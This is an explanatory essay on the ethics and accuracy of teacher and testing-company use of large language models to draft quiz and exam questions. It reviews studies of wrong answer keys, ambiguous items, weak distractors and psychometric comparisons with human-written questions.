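# The ethics of using large language models to write tests and quizzes

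## What is a machine-written test, and what do its makers owe students?

A machine-written test is one in which some or all of the questions began as drafts from a large language model. These models, such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, produce text by predicting what is likely to come next, based on patterns in a vast body of writing. A question that a person later revised still counts as machine-written, because its topic, correct answer and wrong answers all began in the model's draft.

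Software wrote test questions long before chatbots existed. In automatic item generation ("item" is the testing field's word for a question), experts design a template and a program produces variations on it. Bulut, Beiting-Parrish and colleagues (2024), in *The Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Educational Measurement*, explain that this method produced many good questions but took a lot of expert labour, and that the questions tended to resemble one another. Writing questions by hand is slower still. Suárez-Álvarez, He and colleagues (2026), in *Using Artificial Intelligence in Test Construction*, describe the traditional sequence as deciding what the test is for and what it should measure, having specialists write the questions, trying them on a pilot group, and revising them based on the results. They still consider this sequence the gold standard, though an expensive one. A language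 model writes the questions in seconds but leaves the other steps to its user.

### One question, from notes to quiz

Suppose a biology teacher wants a question on osmosis, the movement of water through a membrane towards the side with more dissolved material. The teacher pastes a page of course notes into a chatbot and adds a prompt, which is the instruction the model works from. The prompt asks for one multiple-choice question with four options, suitable for first-year students, that applies the idea to a red blood cell. It also asks the model to mark the correct answer and to build each wrong option on a mistake students really make. A lazier prompt would produce a question too, but Bulut and colleagues warn that vague or leading prompts can yield slanted or false content. The draft comes back:

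> A student puts a red blood cell into distilled water. What happens to the cell?
>
> A. It swells, because water moves in.
> B. It shrinks, because water moves out.
> C. It keeps its size, because the membrane blocks water.
> D. It bursts.
>
> Answer: A

The last line is the answer key, the option that earns the mark. The model produced it the same way as the lines above it. Many current models work through a problem before giving an answer, which helps, but no person has checked any of it yet.

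Options B, C and D are the distractors, wrong answers meant to attract students who do not know the right one. B should attract students who have the direction of flow backwards, and C those who think of a membrane as a wall. D is a mistake because red blood cells in distilled water do burst, so a student who has read ahead could correctly choose it and lose the mark. The teacher replaces it with "It swells, because salt moves in", which is clearly wrong because distilled water contains no salt, but should tempt anyone who confuses the water with what is dissolved in it. The edit is one line long, but the teacher had to know what pure water does to blood cells to make it. The question then goes into Friday's quiz, and the marks are recorded in the gradebook.

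### A chatbot, a quiz tool and a testing company

The teacher in that example worked alone with a general chatbot, and this is the most common arrangement. *From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) reports on surveys by Teacher Tapp, which polls teachers in England every day through an app. These teachers mostly use general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot, because they are easy to reach and often come with software the school already has. Teachers write questions this way to save time. In Michigan Public's *Most K-12 teachers say AI's impact on education will eclipse the internet* (2026), a teacher named Naber says that writing multiple-choice questions used to take "probably upwards of an hour" and now takes five minutes. But Naber writes the prompt, judges the draft and sets the test alone, so nobody else sees the questions before the students do.

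Universities and schools increasingly offer the same service inside the learning platform, the website that holds a course's readings, assignments and grades. In Canvas, a large platform, the question writer is off by default, according to GMHEC's *Canvas* support page. A teacher turns it on in the course settings, opens a quiz and presses "Generate with AI". Canvas' *Unlocking Efficiency* explains that the tool can draw on the course's own pages, a typed prompt or an uploaded file, and that the instructor can edit or regenerate each question before adding it. The built-in tool ties questions more closely to the course, at least when the instructor supplies course material. Blackboard, another large platform, can write a first set of questions from the title of the module or test alone, according to the University of Reading's *Blackboard AI Design Assistant* guide. Those questions reflect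 what courses with such a title usually cover, which may differ from what the lecturer taught.

Instructors are still responsible for checking machine-written questions. The University of Southampton's *Blackboard's AI Design Assistant* page reproduces a Blackboard banner telling staff to check the generated content for accuracy and bias. The College for Creative Studies' *IgniteAI Question Authoring for Quizzes* guide states that the Canvas tool can produce plausible but incorrect answers and that staff must review everything.

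Testing companies put many more people and steps between the draft and the student. In *Analytics for Quality Assurance for Item Pools (AQuAP)*, von Davier, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe the process at their employer, Duolingo, whose English test many universities use for admissions. Specialists design a type of question and write its specification, and a model drafts questions to fit. Software screens the drafts for length, grammar and spelling. Human reviewers then check that each question is coherent and targets the intended skill, revise or discard the weak ones, and send the rest for fact-checking. A separate review for fairness and bias follows, and questions that fail it are discarded without revision. The remaining questions are pretested, which means that real test takers answer them before they count towards anyone's score, so that the company can estimate how each one performs.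 The questions then enter the bank from which the company assembles live tests, and staff keep monitoring them for changes in, for example, difficulty or response times.

Such a company needs many questions, because a question that appears too often soon becomes public. von Davier and colleagues divide the number of questions of a given type by the number each session uses, and they recommend a result of at least 20 for high-stakes tests. A bank of 400 questions that supplies 10 per session could run 40 sessions before repeating any. This need for questions helps explain how far machine drafting has spread. ETS, the American company that runs the TOEFL and GRE exams, now starts close to 80 percent of its test content as machine drafts, according to *Trust as a Product Feature* by its head of AI products, Jackson (2026). Jackson adds that each draft must pass a structured review before use.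 Both accounts come from inside the companies, so they are better evidence of what the process is than of how well it works.

Counting the teachers who do this is harder, because pollsters group tasks differently. Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026) covered 545 American school teachers in April and May. Of these, 62 percent had used AI in their work, and 69 percent of that group had used it for study guides, quizzes or classroom materials. That is about 43 percent of all teachers, some of whom will have made worksheets but never a quiz. Wespieser's figures for England separate the tasks. Among teachers who had used AI for schoolwork, 50 percent had used it for quizzes and 45 percent for test materials, rising to 64 and 54 percent in secondary schools. Only 12 percent had never used AI, so roughly two in five of all teachers in England have made a test or quiz with it. Regular use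 is lower. In Gallup's *Teaching for Tomorrow* (2025), 25 percent of American teachers made assessments with AI at least once a month. Langreo (2026), in *Why Teacher AI Use Has Plateaued, and What Could Come Next*, reports that educators' overall use of AI held steady over the following year.

### How testers judge a question

However a question is produced, specialists judge it and the test it belongs to by four ideas. The first is validity, which is how well the evidence supports the conclusions people draw from a score. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) stresses that validity belongs to the use of the score. The same test can therefore be valid for one purpose and useless for another. A quiz may show who followed a lesson on osmosis, but not who should enter medical school. The second is reliability, which is how far scores would stay the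 same if students took the test again, or took another version, without having learned anything in between.

Burstein and LaFlair connect the two using the work of the measurement theorist Michael Kane. Anyone who relies on a score assumes that the scoring was sound, that the score would be similar on another occasion, and that performance on the test carries over outside it. Each assumption depends on the one before, so if the answer key is wrong, good evidence for the later assumptions cannot make up for it.

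The other two ideas, difficulty and discrimination, describe single questions and can be calculated with arithmetic alone. Ten students answer the edited osmosis question in a quiz with 20 other questions.

| Student | Score on the other 20 | Answer chosen | Correct (key A)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | A | yes |
| 2 | 18 | A | yes |
| 3 | 17 | A | yes |
| 4 | 16 | D | no |
| 5 | 15 | A | yes |
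| 6 | 13 | A | yes |
| 7 | 12 | B | no |
| 8 | 10 | A | yes |
| 9 | 9 | B | no |
| 10 | 7 | B | no |

A question's difficulty is the share of students who answer it correctly, so if 6 out of 10 do, its difficulty is 0.6. The name is misleading because a higher number means an easier question.

Discrimination is how well the question separates strong students from weak ones (it has nothing to do with prejudice). The simplest version subtracts the success rate of the bottom half from that of the top half. Four of the top five students were right and two of the bottom five, so the result is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4. Testing companies usually prefer a correlation, which uses every score:

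r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average score on the other questions among students who got this one right (15.3), M₀ is the average among those who got it wrong (11.0), s is the standard deviation of all ten scores (3.85), and p is the difficulty (0.6). The result is about 0.55. Both versions range from −1 to 1, and both are well above zero here, as they should be.

Suppose the model had marked B as the answer and the teacher had missed the error. The students' choices stay the same, but only students 7, 9 and 10 earn the mark. Difficulty falls to 0.3. Discrimination becomes 0 − 0.6 = −0.6 by the simple method and about −0.73 by the correlation. A negative value means that weaker students did better than stronger ones on this question, and a wrong answer key is one of the first causes a tester would suspect.

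If student 8 had picked B under the correct key, that one answer would have raised the simple measure from 0.4 to 0.6. A teacher with a single class therefore gets only a rough estimate after the marks are in, while a company that pretests on a large group gets a steadier one before any mark depends on it. Neither statistic can show that a question tests the right thing. If the osmosis question were surrounded by a page of dense prose, good readers would do best on it. They also tend to do well on the other 20 questions, so discrimination would look high even though the question had partly become a reading test.

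### Why a test creates obligations

Tests raised moral questions before machines wrote them, because people act on scores. Universities admit or reject foreign applicants partly on their English test scores, and licensing boards use tests to decide who may practise a profession. Bulut and colleagues point out that a test nobody has properly tried out can lead to false conclusions about a student's abilities, which can then steer the student's education.

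Students are also badly placed to object. They don't see the test in advance, and refusing to take it means giving up whatever it controls access to. Large testing programmes have good reason to keep questions secret, since a question that circulates rewards memory over skill. Von Davier and colleagues cite a common standard that no question should reach more than about one in five test takers. But secrecy means students must take the test's quality on trust. The maker knows who or what drafted each question, whether anyone reviewed it, and how it performed in a pilot, while students see each question for a minute or two and later get a score. Because the maker has nearly all the information and could have prevented an error whose consequences fall almost entirely on students, it is reasonable to ask more of the maker.

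All of this applies equally to questions that people write, and teachers wrote bad ones for centuries, so the duties themselves are old. The machine reduces the effort behind each question. Someone who spends an hour writing ten questions has to think about every option, whereas a set made in five minutes may contain options that nobody has thought about. Among the teachers in Wespieser's survey who had never used AI, 35 percent believed it would save them no time because the output needs checking. Teachers could also spend the saved time on checking, and students might then get a better test than before.

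The makers of a test owe students accuracy, fairness, openness and answerability. Accuracy means clear questions, correct answer keys and a test that measures what it should. Fairness means that a student's background does not make a question harder for reasons unrelated to the subject. Openness means that students, and others who rely on the scores, can find out how the test was made. Answerability means that an identifiable person or body will hear a complaint and correct the error and its effects.

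How much each duty requires depends on the stakes, meaning the consequences of the score. The stakes depend on how a test is used, so they can change even if the test stays the same. For example, a practice quiz becomes a graded one when a teacher decides to count it.

Every test should meet a minimum standard of accuracy, whatever its stakes. Students learn from practice quizzes, so a wrong answer key teaches them something false even if they lose no marks. Burstein and LaFlair write that high-stakes tests require more and better evidence. In practice, showing that such a test is accurate takes pretesting and outside review, while a classroom quiz might need only one careful reading by a teacher who knows the subject. The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, the profession's rulebook, are based on the same idea.

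Checking for fairness begins with the same careful reading, since a teacher can spot a question that requires knowing the rules of baseball. The statistical check looks for questions that are harder for one group than for another of equal overall ability, but it needs far more students than a class contains. Large programmes have enough students to run it, so they have no excuse for skipping it.

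A teacher can hand back a quiz, go through every answer and mention that a chatbot drafted it, without doing any harm. The makers of an admissions test cannot publish questions that are still in use without ruining them. They owe candidates openness about their methods, reviews and results instead, and they owe more of it because candidates cannot inspect the questions for themselves.

Responsibility for a faulty question is clearest in a classroom, where a student can point out the error and the teacher can quickly change the mark. In a large testing programme, the fault may lie with the model, the company that ran it, the reviewer who passed the question or the institution that relied on the score. Bulut and colleagues warn that accountability becomes ambiguous when automated tests contain errors. In the Ipsos poll, 23 percent of teachers said their school had a formal policy on teachers'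 use of AI, and 75 percent said it had none. Most teachers who draft quizzes with a chatbot have to work out for themselves what checking they owe students and what to do when a student finds a mistake they missed.

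## Are the questions and answer keys correct?

Most machine-written questions are correct. In two studies that medical experts published in 2026, models from the leading American companies marked a wrong or doubtful answer as correct in 0% to 10% of their questions, depending on the subject. But a quiz contains many questions, so even a low error rate can leave a wrong answer in the key, and questions can have other faults.

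### Five kinds of error

A large language model writes the answer key the same way it writes the question, by predicting likely text. It doesn't look up the answer or work it out unless the user turns on a search tool or the model reasons at length first.

The most obvious error is a wrong answer key. *Reliable isomorphic physics problem generation with large language models* (Wu and Ismaili, 2026) presents a system that rewrites a teacher's physics questions with new settings and numbers. One of its questions placed a signal 4 megametres along one axis and 7 along the other, and asked for its distance from the base, which is √(4² + 7²) = √65, or about 8.06. Option B was 8 and option D was "None of the above". The system marked D as correct, with the explanation that 8.06 is not exactly 8. A student who sensibly rounded to 8 and chose B would lose the mark.

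Some questions have two defensible answers, like the first draft of the osmosis question, in which the cell both swelled and burst. A good distractor has to be close to the right answer, and the closer it is, the more likely it is to be right as well. *Prompting the Question* (Lopiano, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of the errors in 300 anatomy questions from GPT-4, an older model, were of this kind. One question asked which embryonic structure gives rise to the bones and connective tissues of the limb, and offered both "lateral plate mesoderm" and "somatic mesoderm", which is part of the lateral plate mesoderm.

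Fill-in-the-blank questions are more prone to errors in the answer key, because the key has to list every acceptable answer. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *The Architect, the Adversary, and the Judge*, generated English questions for American schools and had another AI system grade them. More than 98 percent of the multiple-choice questions from the two strongest models passed. Of the fill-in-the-blank questions, 83 to 97 percent passed, depending on which of five models wrote them. When the team added rules to stop the keys accepting wrong answers, the keys began to leave out right ones. The exact percentages are not very reliable, because three other AI judges agreed only weakly with the first about which questions to fail, but all of them found the same gap between the two formats.

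A question can also rest on a false premise. *When AI Evaluates Its Own Work* (Geisler and Kortemeyer, 2025) points out that a model asked for a question will nearly always produce one, whether or not it is sound. In *Quality assurance and validity of AI-generated single best answer questions* (2025), Ahmed, Kerr and O'Malley at the University of St Andrews gave GPT-4 a learning outcome about British medicines legislation. GPT-4 wrote a question asking which diabetes drug is the right first treatment "according to UK medicine legislation", though no such law exists. Asking a model to solve the question is an unreliable way to find this fault. The review *Large Language Models Don't Make Sense of Word Problems* (2025) reports that even the most advanced models of the time ignored what was wrong with 30 to 40 percent of nonsensical problems.

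Outdated facts come from the model's training text, which stops at a certain date and contains far more about an old rule than about its recent replacement. For example, the International League Against Epilepsy revised its classification of seizures in 2025, and Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Leveraging large language models to generate multiple-choice questions for epilepsy education* that plausible-looking options may still use the old terms. *AI-generated multiple-choice questions in health science education* describes a related fault, in which a question presents one region's clinical practice as a universal standard. Both faults are hard to spot because a reviewer who learned the old rule or works in that region will agree with the answer key.

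In the fifth kind of error, the key is right but the question gives the answer away. Students learn to pick the longest option, because a true statement often needs qualifications that a false one doesn't. Repeated words are another clue, as when a question asks which muscle flexes the fingers and one option has "flexor" in its name. Lopiano and colleagues found a word from the question repeated in the correct answer in 15 percent of cases. They then wrote seven new prompts, three of which told the model to avoid such clues, but the share was still about 16 percent. Checking with a second model may not catch these clues. In *Assessing multiple-choice question quality in internal medicine*, Claude and Gemini agreed well with experts about which questions were negatively worded, but not about which had conspicuous correct answers. A checker can see that flaw only by imagining how a test taker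 would approach the question.

### What experts found when they checked

Error rates from the first years of chatbots are now out of date. Studies of GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, reported factual errors in 30 to 40 percent of questions. The St Andrews panel rejected 68 of 220 medical questions (31 percent) written with GPT-4, some for errors and some for covering material students had not been taught. Lopiano and colleagues judged 20 percent of their first 300 questions inaccurate. When they asked for harder questions built around patients, the figure rose to 30 percent.

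GPT-4o, a later model, did better on facts. *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education* (Law, So and colleagues, 2025) tested 100 questions it wrote for the entrance exam to emergency medicine training in Hong Kong. Six contained factual errors, and 11 had several correct answers or none. In *AI-augmented versus expert-authored multiple-choice questions* (Anschuetz, Stricker and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o drafted 90 questions for a Swiss specialist exam in gynaecology and obstetrics. Only 45 were good enough to show to the exam's review board, which approved 23. Most of the drafts excluded before that review were too simple or badly constructed, and only 12 of the 90 were rejected for factual inaccuracy, clinical irrelevance or an unclear case description. *Large Language Models for the National Radiological Technologist Licensure Examination in Japan* (Ito,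 Ishibashi and colleagues, 2025) tested o3, a model that reasons before it answers. Experts gave its 192 questions an average of 4.18 out of 5 for factual accuracy, but an average doesn't show how many answer keys were wrong.

Two studies from 2026 count the wrong answer keys. Qin, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for diabetic retinopathy multiple-choice question generation*, tested five models in March on an eye disease caused by diabetes. Li and colleagues tested seven models, most of them newer, on epilepsy. Each model wrote 60 questions to a fixed plan without searching the web, and two specialists judged them without knowing which model wrote which. Both teams also counted a key as wrong if it was ambiguous or if the model's own explanation did not support it.

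| Maker | Qin and colleagues: eye disease, correct keys out of 60 | Li and colleagues: epilepsy, correct keys out of 60 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 60 (GPT-5.4) | 57 (GPT-5.6) |
| Google | 60 (Gemini 3) | 54 (Gemini-3.5) |
| Anthropic | not tested | 59 (Claude-5) |
| Moonshot | not tested | 57 (Kimi-K3) |
| DeepSeek | 58 (DeepSeek-V3.1) | 43 (DeepSeek-V4) |
| Alibaba | 55 (Qwen3-Max) | 44 (Qwen3.8) |
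| ByteDance | 55 (Doubao) | 37 (Doubao-2.1) |

All five makers in both columns did worse on epilepsy, although most of their models there were newer. The models are unlikely to have become worse at medicine in a few months, so the subject and the judges must account for most of the gap. The reviewers clearly differed in strictness. Qin's reviewers considered 80 to 90 percent of each model's questions ready for use, while Li's passed 2 out of 420. Even a perfect score of 60 correct keys out of 60 is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 6 percent.

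The two papers report identical figures, to the third decimal place, for reviewer agreement on five of the six rating scales, although the questions and the reviewers were different. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence. A copying error in one of the papers would explain the match and would not by itself affect the counts of correct keys, but another team should repeat both studies before anyone relies heavily on them.

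Outside medicine, errors seem rarest where software can check the answer. In Wu and Ismaili's study, two physicists judged 247 questions that the system had made from 13 originals. All of the purely mathematical questions were solvable as written, as were 92 percent of the calculations set in a story and 76 percent of the conceptual questions, which depend on their wording. In *Mathematics Teachers Interactions with a Multi-Agent System for Personalized Problem Generation* (2026), teachers who used a system with a built-in error check reported no mathematical mistakes in the finished problems, though some of their students complained that a problem "didn't make sense". Error rates are higher where the answer depends on a recent revision, a fine distinction or a professional judgement. This is true of specialised medicine and, as the disputed questions on California's bar exam suggest, of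 law.

### What a 3 percent error rate does to a quiz

Suppose 3 percent of a model's answer keys are wrong, which is in the range of the better results above, and a teacher uses 40 of its questions unchecked. The chance that all 40 keys are right is 0.97⁴⁰, or about 0.30, so the quiz has about a 70 percent chance of containing at least one wrong key. At an error rate of 1 percent, the chance is still 33 percent. For the chance to fall below 5 percent, the model could get no more than about one key in 780 wrong.

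The calculation assumes that errors are independent. In practice they probably cluster in tricky topics, so more quizzes have no errors than the formula predicts, and a few contain several wrong keys.

One wrong answer key changes a student's score by only a single mark, but near the pass mark that can decide whether the student passes. Suppose the pass mark is 24 out of 40, and two students each have 23 marks from the other 39 questions. If the first chooses the correct answer to the mis-keyed question and the second chooses the wrong option that the key marks as correct, the first fails and the second passes.

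| What the teacher does | First student (chose the correct answer) | Second student (chose the wrong answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the wrong key in place | 23 of 40, fails | 24 of 40, passes |
| Corrects the key | 24 of 40, passes | 23 of 40, fails |
| Drops the question, keeps the pass mark at 60 percent | 23 of 39 (59 percent), fails | 23 of 39 (59 percent), fails |
| Gives everyone the mark | 24 of 40, passes | 24 of 40, passes |

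When the answer key is wrong, a student who knows the right answer loses the mark, and a student who gives the key's wrong answer gets it. Most teachers would probably start by dropping the question, but then the student who knew the answer still gets no credit for it.

### Are people any better?

People also write wrong answer keys. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) gave several models existing statistics exams and rechecked every multiple-choice question on which nearly all the models disagreed with the key. In a high-school exam, 2 of the 25 keys were wrong. The check found no wrong keys among the 48 multiple-choice questions in two other exams, so the overall rate was just under 3 percent, though this method would miss any mistake that the models shared with the key. In the Swiss exam, Anschuetz and colleagues had to remove 5 of the 94 human-written questions afterwards for factual or formal reasons,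 even though a board had approved all of them and earlier candidates had already answered them.

The highest error rate comes from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-written questions for testing AI. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of the 99 physics questions its reviewers examined closely had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. This rate probably overstates how often experts make mistakes, because the collection's makers wanted questions that AI models would get wrong, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

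Direct comparisons with human-written questions are uncommon. *The use of large language models in generating multiple choice questions* (Riehm, Nanji and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 15 studies from the health professions, only five of which included human-written questions. GPT-4 did about as well as people on relevance, clarity and distractors, but the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence "very low", and the pooled comparison with people did not cover correctness. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Generate Multiple-Choice Questions for Ophthalmology Education* (Gholami, Mummert and colleagues, 2025), ten eye specialists rated machine-written questions as comparable to a committee's on five qualities, but these did not include the accuracy of the answer key.

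The Hong Kong study is more useful here because the same reviewers checked 100 questions from GPT-4o and 100 from a panel of 26 specialists. They found 6 factual errors in GPT-4o's questions and 4 in the specialists', a difference that could easily be due to chance. But 11 of GPT-4o's questions had several correct answers or none, compared with 1 of the specialists'. The reviewers knew which questions GPT-4o had written, which may have made them stricter with it. They were also strict with the specialists, though, finding 24 grammar or spelling errors in their questions and none in GPT-4o's.

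Rejecting many questions is also normal. *Automated item evaluation* (Maeda and Lu, 2026) studied 52,759 questions from Smarter Balanced, an American programme of state school tests. The programme had permanently rejected 34 percent of them, for reasons including faulty content, possible bias, poor statistics and lost data. So the 31 percent rejection rate at St Andrews is not alarming in itself. But Smarter Balanced reviews its questions and tries most of them out on students, and a teacher using a chatbot has no such process.

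Requiring models to be no worse than people has some merit as a standard. A wrong key does a student the same harm whether a person or a machine wrote it, and a school that accepted mistakes from teachers but not from machines would be applying a double standard. But the human error rate varies with who wrote the questions and how many colleagues read them. In the examples above, it ran from under 3 percent to 16 percent.

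The standard also doesn't account for quantity. A teacher who used to set one quiz a week and now sets three, with the same error rate, gives students three times as many wrong answer keys, though also three times as much practice. Thousands of teachers use the same few chatbots, so one model's mistake can turn up in many schools, whereas a teacher's own mistake usually affects only one classroom.

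The main reason to hold AI-written tests to a higher standard than human-written ones is the time saved. In Hong Kong, the specialists spent 71 hours writing their questions, while the GPT-4o set took 2. Reviewing and correcting took about 20 hours for either set. A few of the nearly 70 hours saved would have been enough for another round of checks. If such checks work, which is a separate question, a test maker who has saved that much time has no good reason to stop at the human error rate, and would do better to treat it as an upper limit.

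### Wrong answers in practice quizzes

A wrong answer key in a practice quiz doesn't lower students' grades, but it teaches them something false. Ahmed and colleagues cite evidence that answering questions from memory is one of the more effective ways to study, and it presumably reinforces a wrong answer just as well if the quiz marks it as right. A student who reasons correctly but is marked wrong may well drop the correct belief. Students who are practising are often unsure of the material, so they are badly placed to dispute the key.

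Exams have some protection against wrong answer keys, because many students answer the same question. A wrong key leaves a strange pattern in the results, and students who lost marks have a reason to complain. A student who asks a chatbot for practice questions at home has neither safeguard. Geisler and Kortemeyer studied 34 physics students who generated and attempted 543 practice problems while preparing for an exam, with only basic automatic checks in place, and they describe the quality as often insufficient. In one of their examples, GPT-5.2 was asked for a problem about a toy car on a looping track. It wrote three sound parts and solved them correctly, then added an optional fourth with a formula for the force between car and track that adds the car's full weight all the way round. That is right at the bottom of the loop but wrong at the top, where the weight pulls the car away from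 the track. A student who had just checked the first three answers would have little reason to doubt the fourth.

The explanations that come with practice questions can be wrong even when the key is right. For *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025), two of the researchers read 2,389 comments that a model had written on students' answers to a statistics mock exam. About 7 percent contained at least one error. Every comment was correct for 13 of the 38 tasks, while two tasks had more than 30 faulty comments each. The model told some students they were wrong when they had started from an intermediate value supplied by the exam, which was allowed.

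Commercial question banks may carry the same risk. *Artificial Professionalism*, a study of a British exam that tests doctors on professional dilemmas, notes that these banks increasingly include machine-written material. It cites an experiment in which expert judges, without knowing the source, rated machine-written exam questions almost as highly as human ones but rated the machine's answers below those of clinicians. A doctor who judges a question bank by how professional its questions look could easily trust its answers too much.

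## Do machine-written questions measure knowledge as well as human-written ones?

A question can have a correct answer key and still reveal almost nothing about who knows the subject. Suppose the osmosis question kept its right answer, A, but its distractors were "It turns blue", "It catches fire" and "It becomes a white blood cell". An expert would find no error in it, but nearly every student would choose A, whether or not they understood osmosis.

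When machine-written questions differ in difficulty from human-written ones, they are usually easier. More of their wrong answer options also go unchosen. In most studies, they separate strong students from weak ones as well as human-written questions do. In the rest, including the two that used the most recent models, they do worse.

### How item response theory describes a question

The share of students who answer a question correctly depends on who takes the test. A class of future doctors would make the osmosis question look easy. Item response theory, the framework behind most large modern tests, gets round this by placing students and questions on one scale. Its two-parameter model gives the probability P that a student answers correctly:

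P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the student's ability, on a scale where the average student is at 0 and most students fall between −2 and 2. The question's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a student has an even chance of getting it right. A higher b means a harder question, unlike the share-correct measure, where a higher value means an easier one. The question's discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance of a correct answer rises with ability around b, and e is a constant, about 2.718.

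Two questions can both have average difficulty (b = 0) but differ in discrimination, with a = 1.3 for one and a = 0.4 for the other. On the first, a student of ability θ = 1 has a 79 percent chance of answering correctly, and a student at θ = −1 has a 21 percent chance. On the second, their chances are 60 and 40 percent, so a wrong answer is only weak evidence of low ability. *FoundationalASSIST* (2026), which presents a dataset of students' answers, notes that a question with low discrimination gives little diagnostic information however hard or easy it is.

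Under the same theory, the information a question gives about a student is a² × P × (1 − P). For an average student, that is 0.42 on the sharper question and 0.04 on the blunter one. A teacher would need ten or eleven blunt questions to learn as much as from one sharp one, though both kinds could look equally good on the page.

Estimating a question's discrimination (a) and difficulty (b) takes many answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Q&A Test*, Wróblewska, Grabek and colleagues (2025) cite a guideline of about 500 test takers, but they fit the model to 45 students who took a quiz written by GPT-4o in a university course. The abstract reports strong discrimination, but the paper's estimates of a are negative for 10 of the 17 usable questions, which would mean that better students did worse on them. The researchers also included the students' star ratings of the questions in the model, so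 "ability" may partly mean how readily students give high ratings. Most researchers with small groups instead use simpler statistics, either the gap between top and bottom students on a question or the question's correlation with the rest of the test.

### A study in 91 college classes

*Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (Isley, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) covered 1,686 students in 91 classes at American colleges, enough to use the full statistical model. The team gave o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, each course's description, syllabus and past homework or exams. The prompt also included five questions from a 2012 practice paper for Advanced Placement (AP) statistics, an exam that American high-school students take for college credit.

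The model wrote multiple-choice questions one at a time. Another call to o3-mini, the judge, labelled each one good or bad, and the program added some good and some bad questions to the prompt as examples. For an advanced biochemistry laboratory course, the judge rejected a question about which mistake would get a report returned ungraded, because it tested course rules rather than biochemistry. Once 20 questions had passed, a final round of judging removed those that did not suit the course or whose answer key the judge disputed. The program then kept the ten that the judge rated hardest.

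Seventy-one classes took exams made in this way. The 20 statistics classes took human-written questions from the AP practice paper. For each class, o3-mini chose ten that fit the course. Neither students nor instructors knew which kind of exam they had. All the students had taken a test of general quantitative reasoning at the start of the semester, so the team could place both groups on one ability scale.

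| | Machine-written exams | AP statistics questions |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,208 | 478 |
| Share of answers that were correct | 60% | 39% |
| Average difficulty (b) | −0.45 | 0.35 |
| Average discrimination (a) | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| Questions with low discrimination | 0% | 8% |
| Reliability of a ten-question exam at its best point | 0.79 | 0.72 |

According to the paper's summary, the machine-written questions performed comparably to the experts'. That is fair for discrimination, where the gap of about 0.1 in the machine's favour could be chance, since the plausible range runs from −0.09 to 0.25. It is generous for difficulty, because the machine's questions were clearly easier. As a result, the machine-written exams were most precise for students slightly below the average. For students above about θ = 0.75, roughly the top quarter, the AP questions gave more information. An exam of this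 kind is better suited to finding students who have fallen behind than to choosing prizewinners.

Several features of the design limit the comparison. The team did not assign classes to the two kinds of exam at random. Every statistics class got human-written questions and every other class got machine-written ones, so no subject had both. The common scale also assumes that students' ability stayed the same all semester. If the classes with machine-written exams learned more, their questions would look easier than they were. And because the scale combines the quantitative pre-test with the final exam, a chemistry question could get a high discrimination value (a) by measuring general skill with numbers, even if it did not test chemistry.

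The comparison was also uneven because the model tailored its questions to each course, while the experts had written theirs years earlier for high-school students. The team kept only the ten hardest of twenty questions because the drafts had seemed too easy, yet the exams were still easier than the AP questions. A teacher who asks a chatbot for ten questions and uses all ten, without judging or selecting them, will probably get an easier quiz than these classes took.

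### Where the machine's questions fell behind

In three smaller studies in medicine and dentistry, the same test takers answered both kinds of question, which avoids the problem of unmatched classes. In all three, the human-written questions separated strong from weak test takers better.

In *Assessing the Utility of AI Versus Human-Created MCQs in Pediatric Medical Education*, Knight, McGee and Malau-Aduli (2026) compared questions from Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot with 25 written by a consultant paediatrician. In March 2024 they asked Copilot for questions on common topics in children's medicine, using a one-sentence prompt and no course material. They then gave both sets to 159 Australian medical students. Mean discrimination, a measure of how well a question separates stronger students from weaker ones, was 0.19 for Copilot's questions and 0.29 for the consultant's.

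Copilot's worst questions accounted for most of the gap in discrimination. Its five best averaged 0.44, close to the consultant's 0.49, but its five worst averaged −0.07, against the consultant's 0.11. Without those five, Copilot's average would have been about 0.26. A few bad questions in an otherwise reasonable set could therefore give students with the same knowledge different marks. Both sets had a reliability of about 0.76, however, which suggests the practical damage was smaller than the gap in discrimination implies.

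A much newer model did no better. Damor, Gill and colleagues (2026), in *A Psychometric Comparison of Faculty-Authored and Large Language Model-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, had Claude Sonnet 5 write 30 questions on root-canal treatment in July 2026 and used them unedited. Two outside experts, who did not know the source of any question, found no inaccuracies in these or in 30 questions by experienced teachers. Ten other specialists tried to tell the two sets apart and were right only about 29 percent of the time, which is worse than chance.

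More than 85 percent of the 100 dental interns tested got the right answer on 13 of Claude's questions, but on only 3 of the teachers'. Five of Claude's questions had no working distractor, meaning that fewer than 5 percent of the interns chose any given wrong option. None of the teachers' questions had this problem. Discrimination, which measures how well a question separates stronger from weaker test takers, was 0.16 lower on average for Claude's questions, with a plausible range from 0.04 to 0.27.

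Weak distractors would explain much of this. If the three wrong options are implausible, a student who knows little can find the answer by elimination, and the question doesn't distinguish that student from one who knows a lot. Writing good distractors requires knowing the mistakes students make. Teachers learn these from years of marking, while a model has to infer them from text.

Even after editing makes machine-written questions harder, they can still measure knowledge less well than human-written ones. In *Human-Edited Generative AI-Assisted Multiple-Choice Questions in Postgraduate Family Medicine*, Sze, Lim and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT-5.1 draft 30 questions, which clinicians in Singapore then checked and revised, including the wrong answer choices. Clinicians wrote another 30 questions on the same topics without AI. The 73 doctors who answered both sets were preparing for a national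 exam, and they scored lower on the machine-drafted questions, averaging 19.1 out of 30 against 21.1 on the others. But the machine-drafted set was also less reliable (0.38 against 0.60), and the better doctors did worse than the weaker ones on 6 of its questions, compared with 3 of the clinicians' questions.

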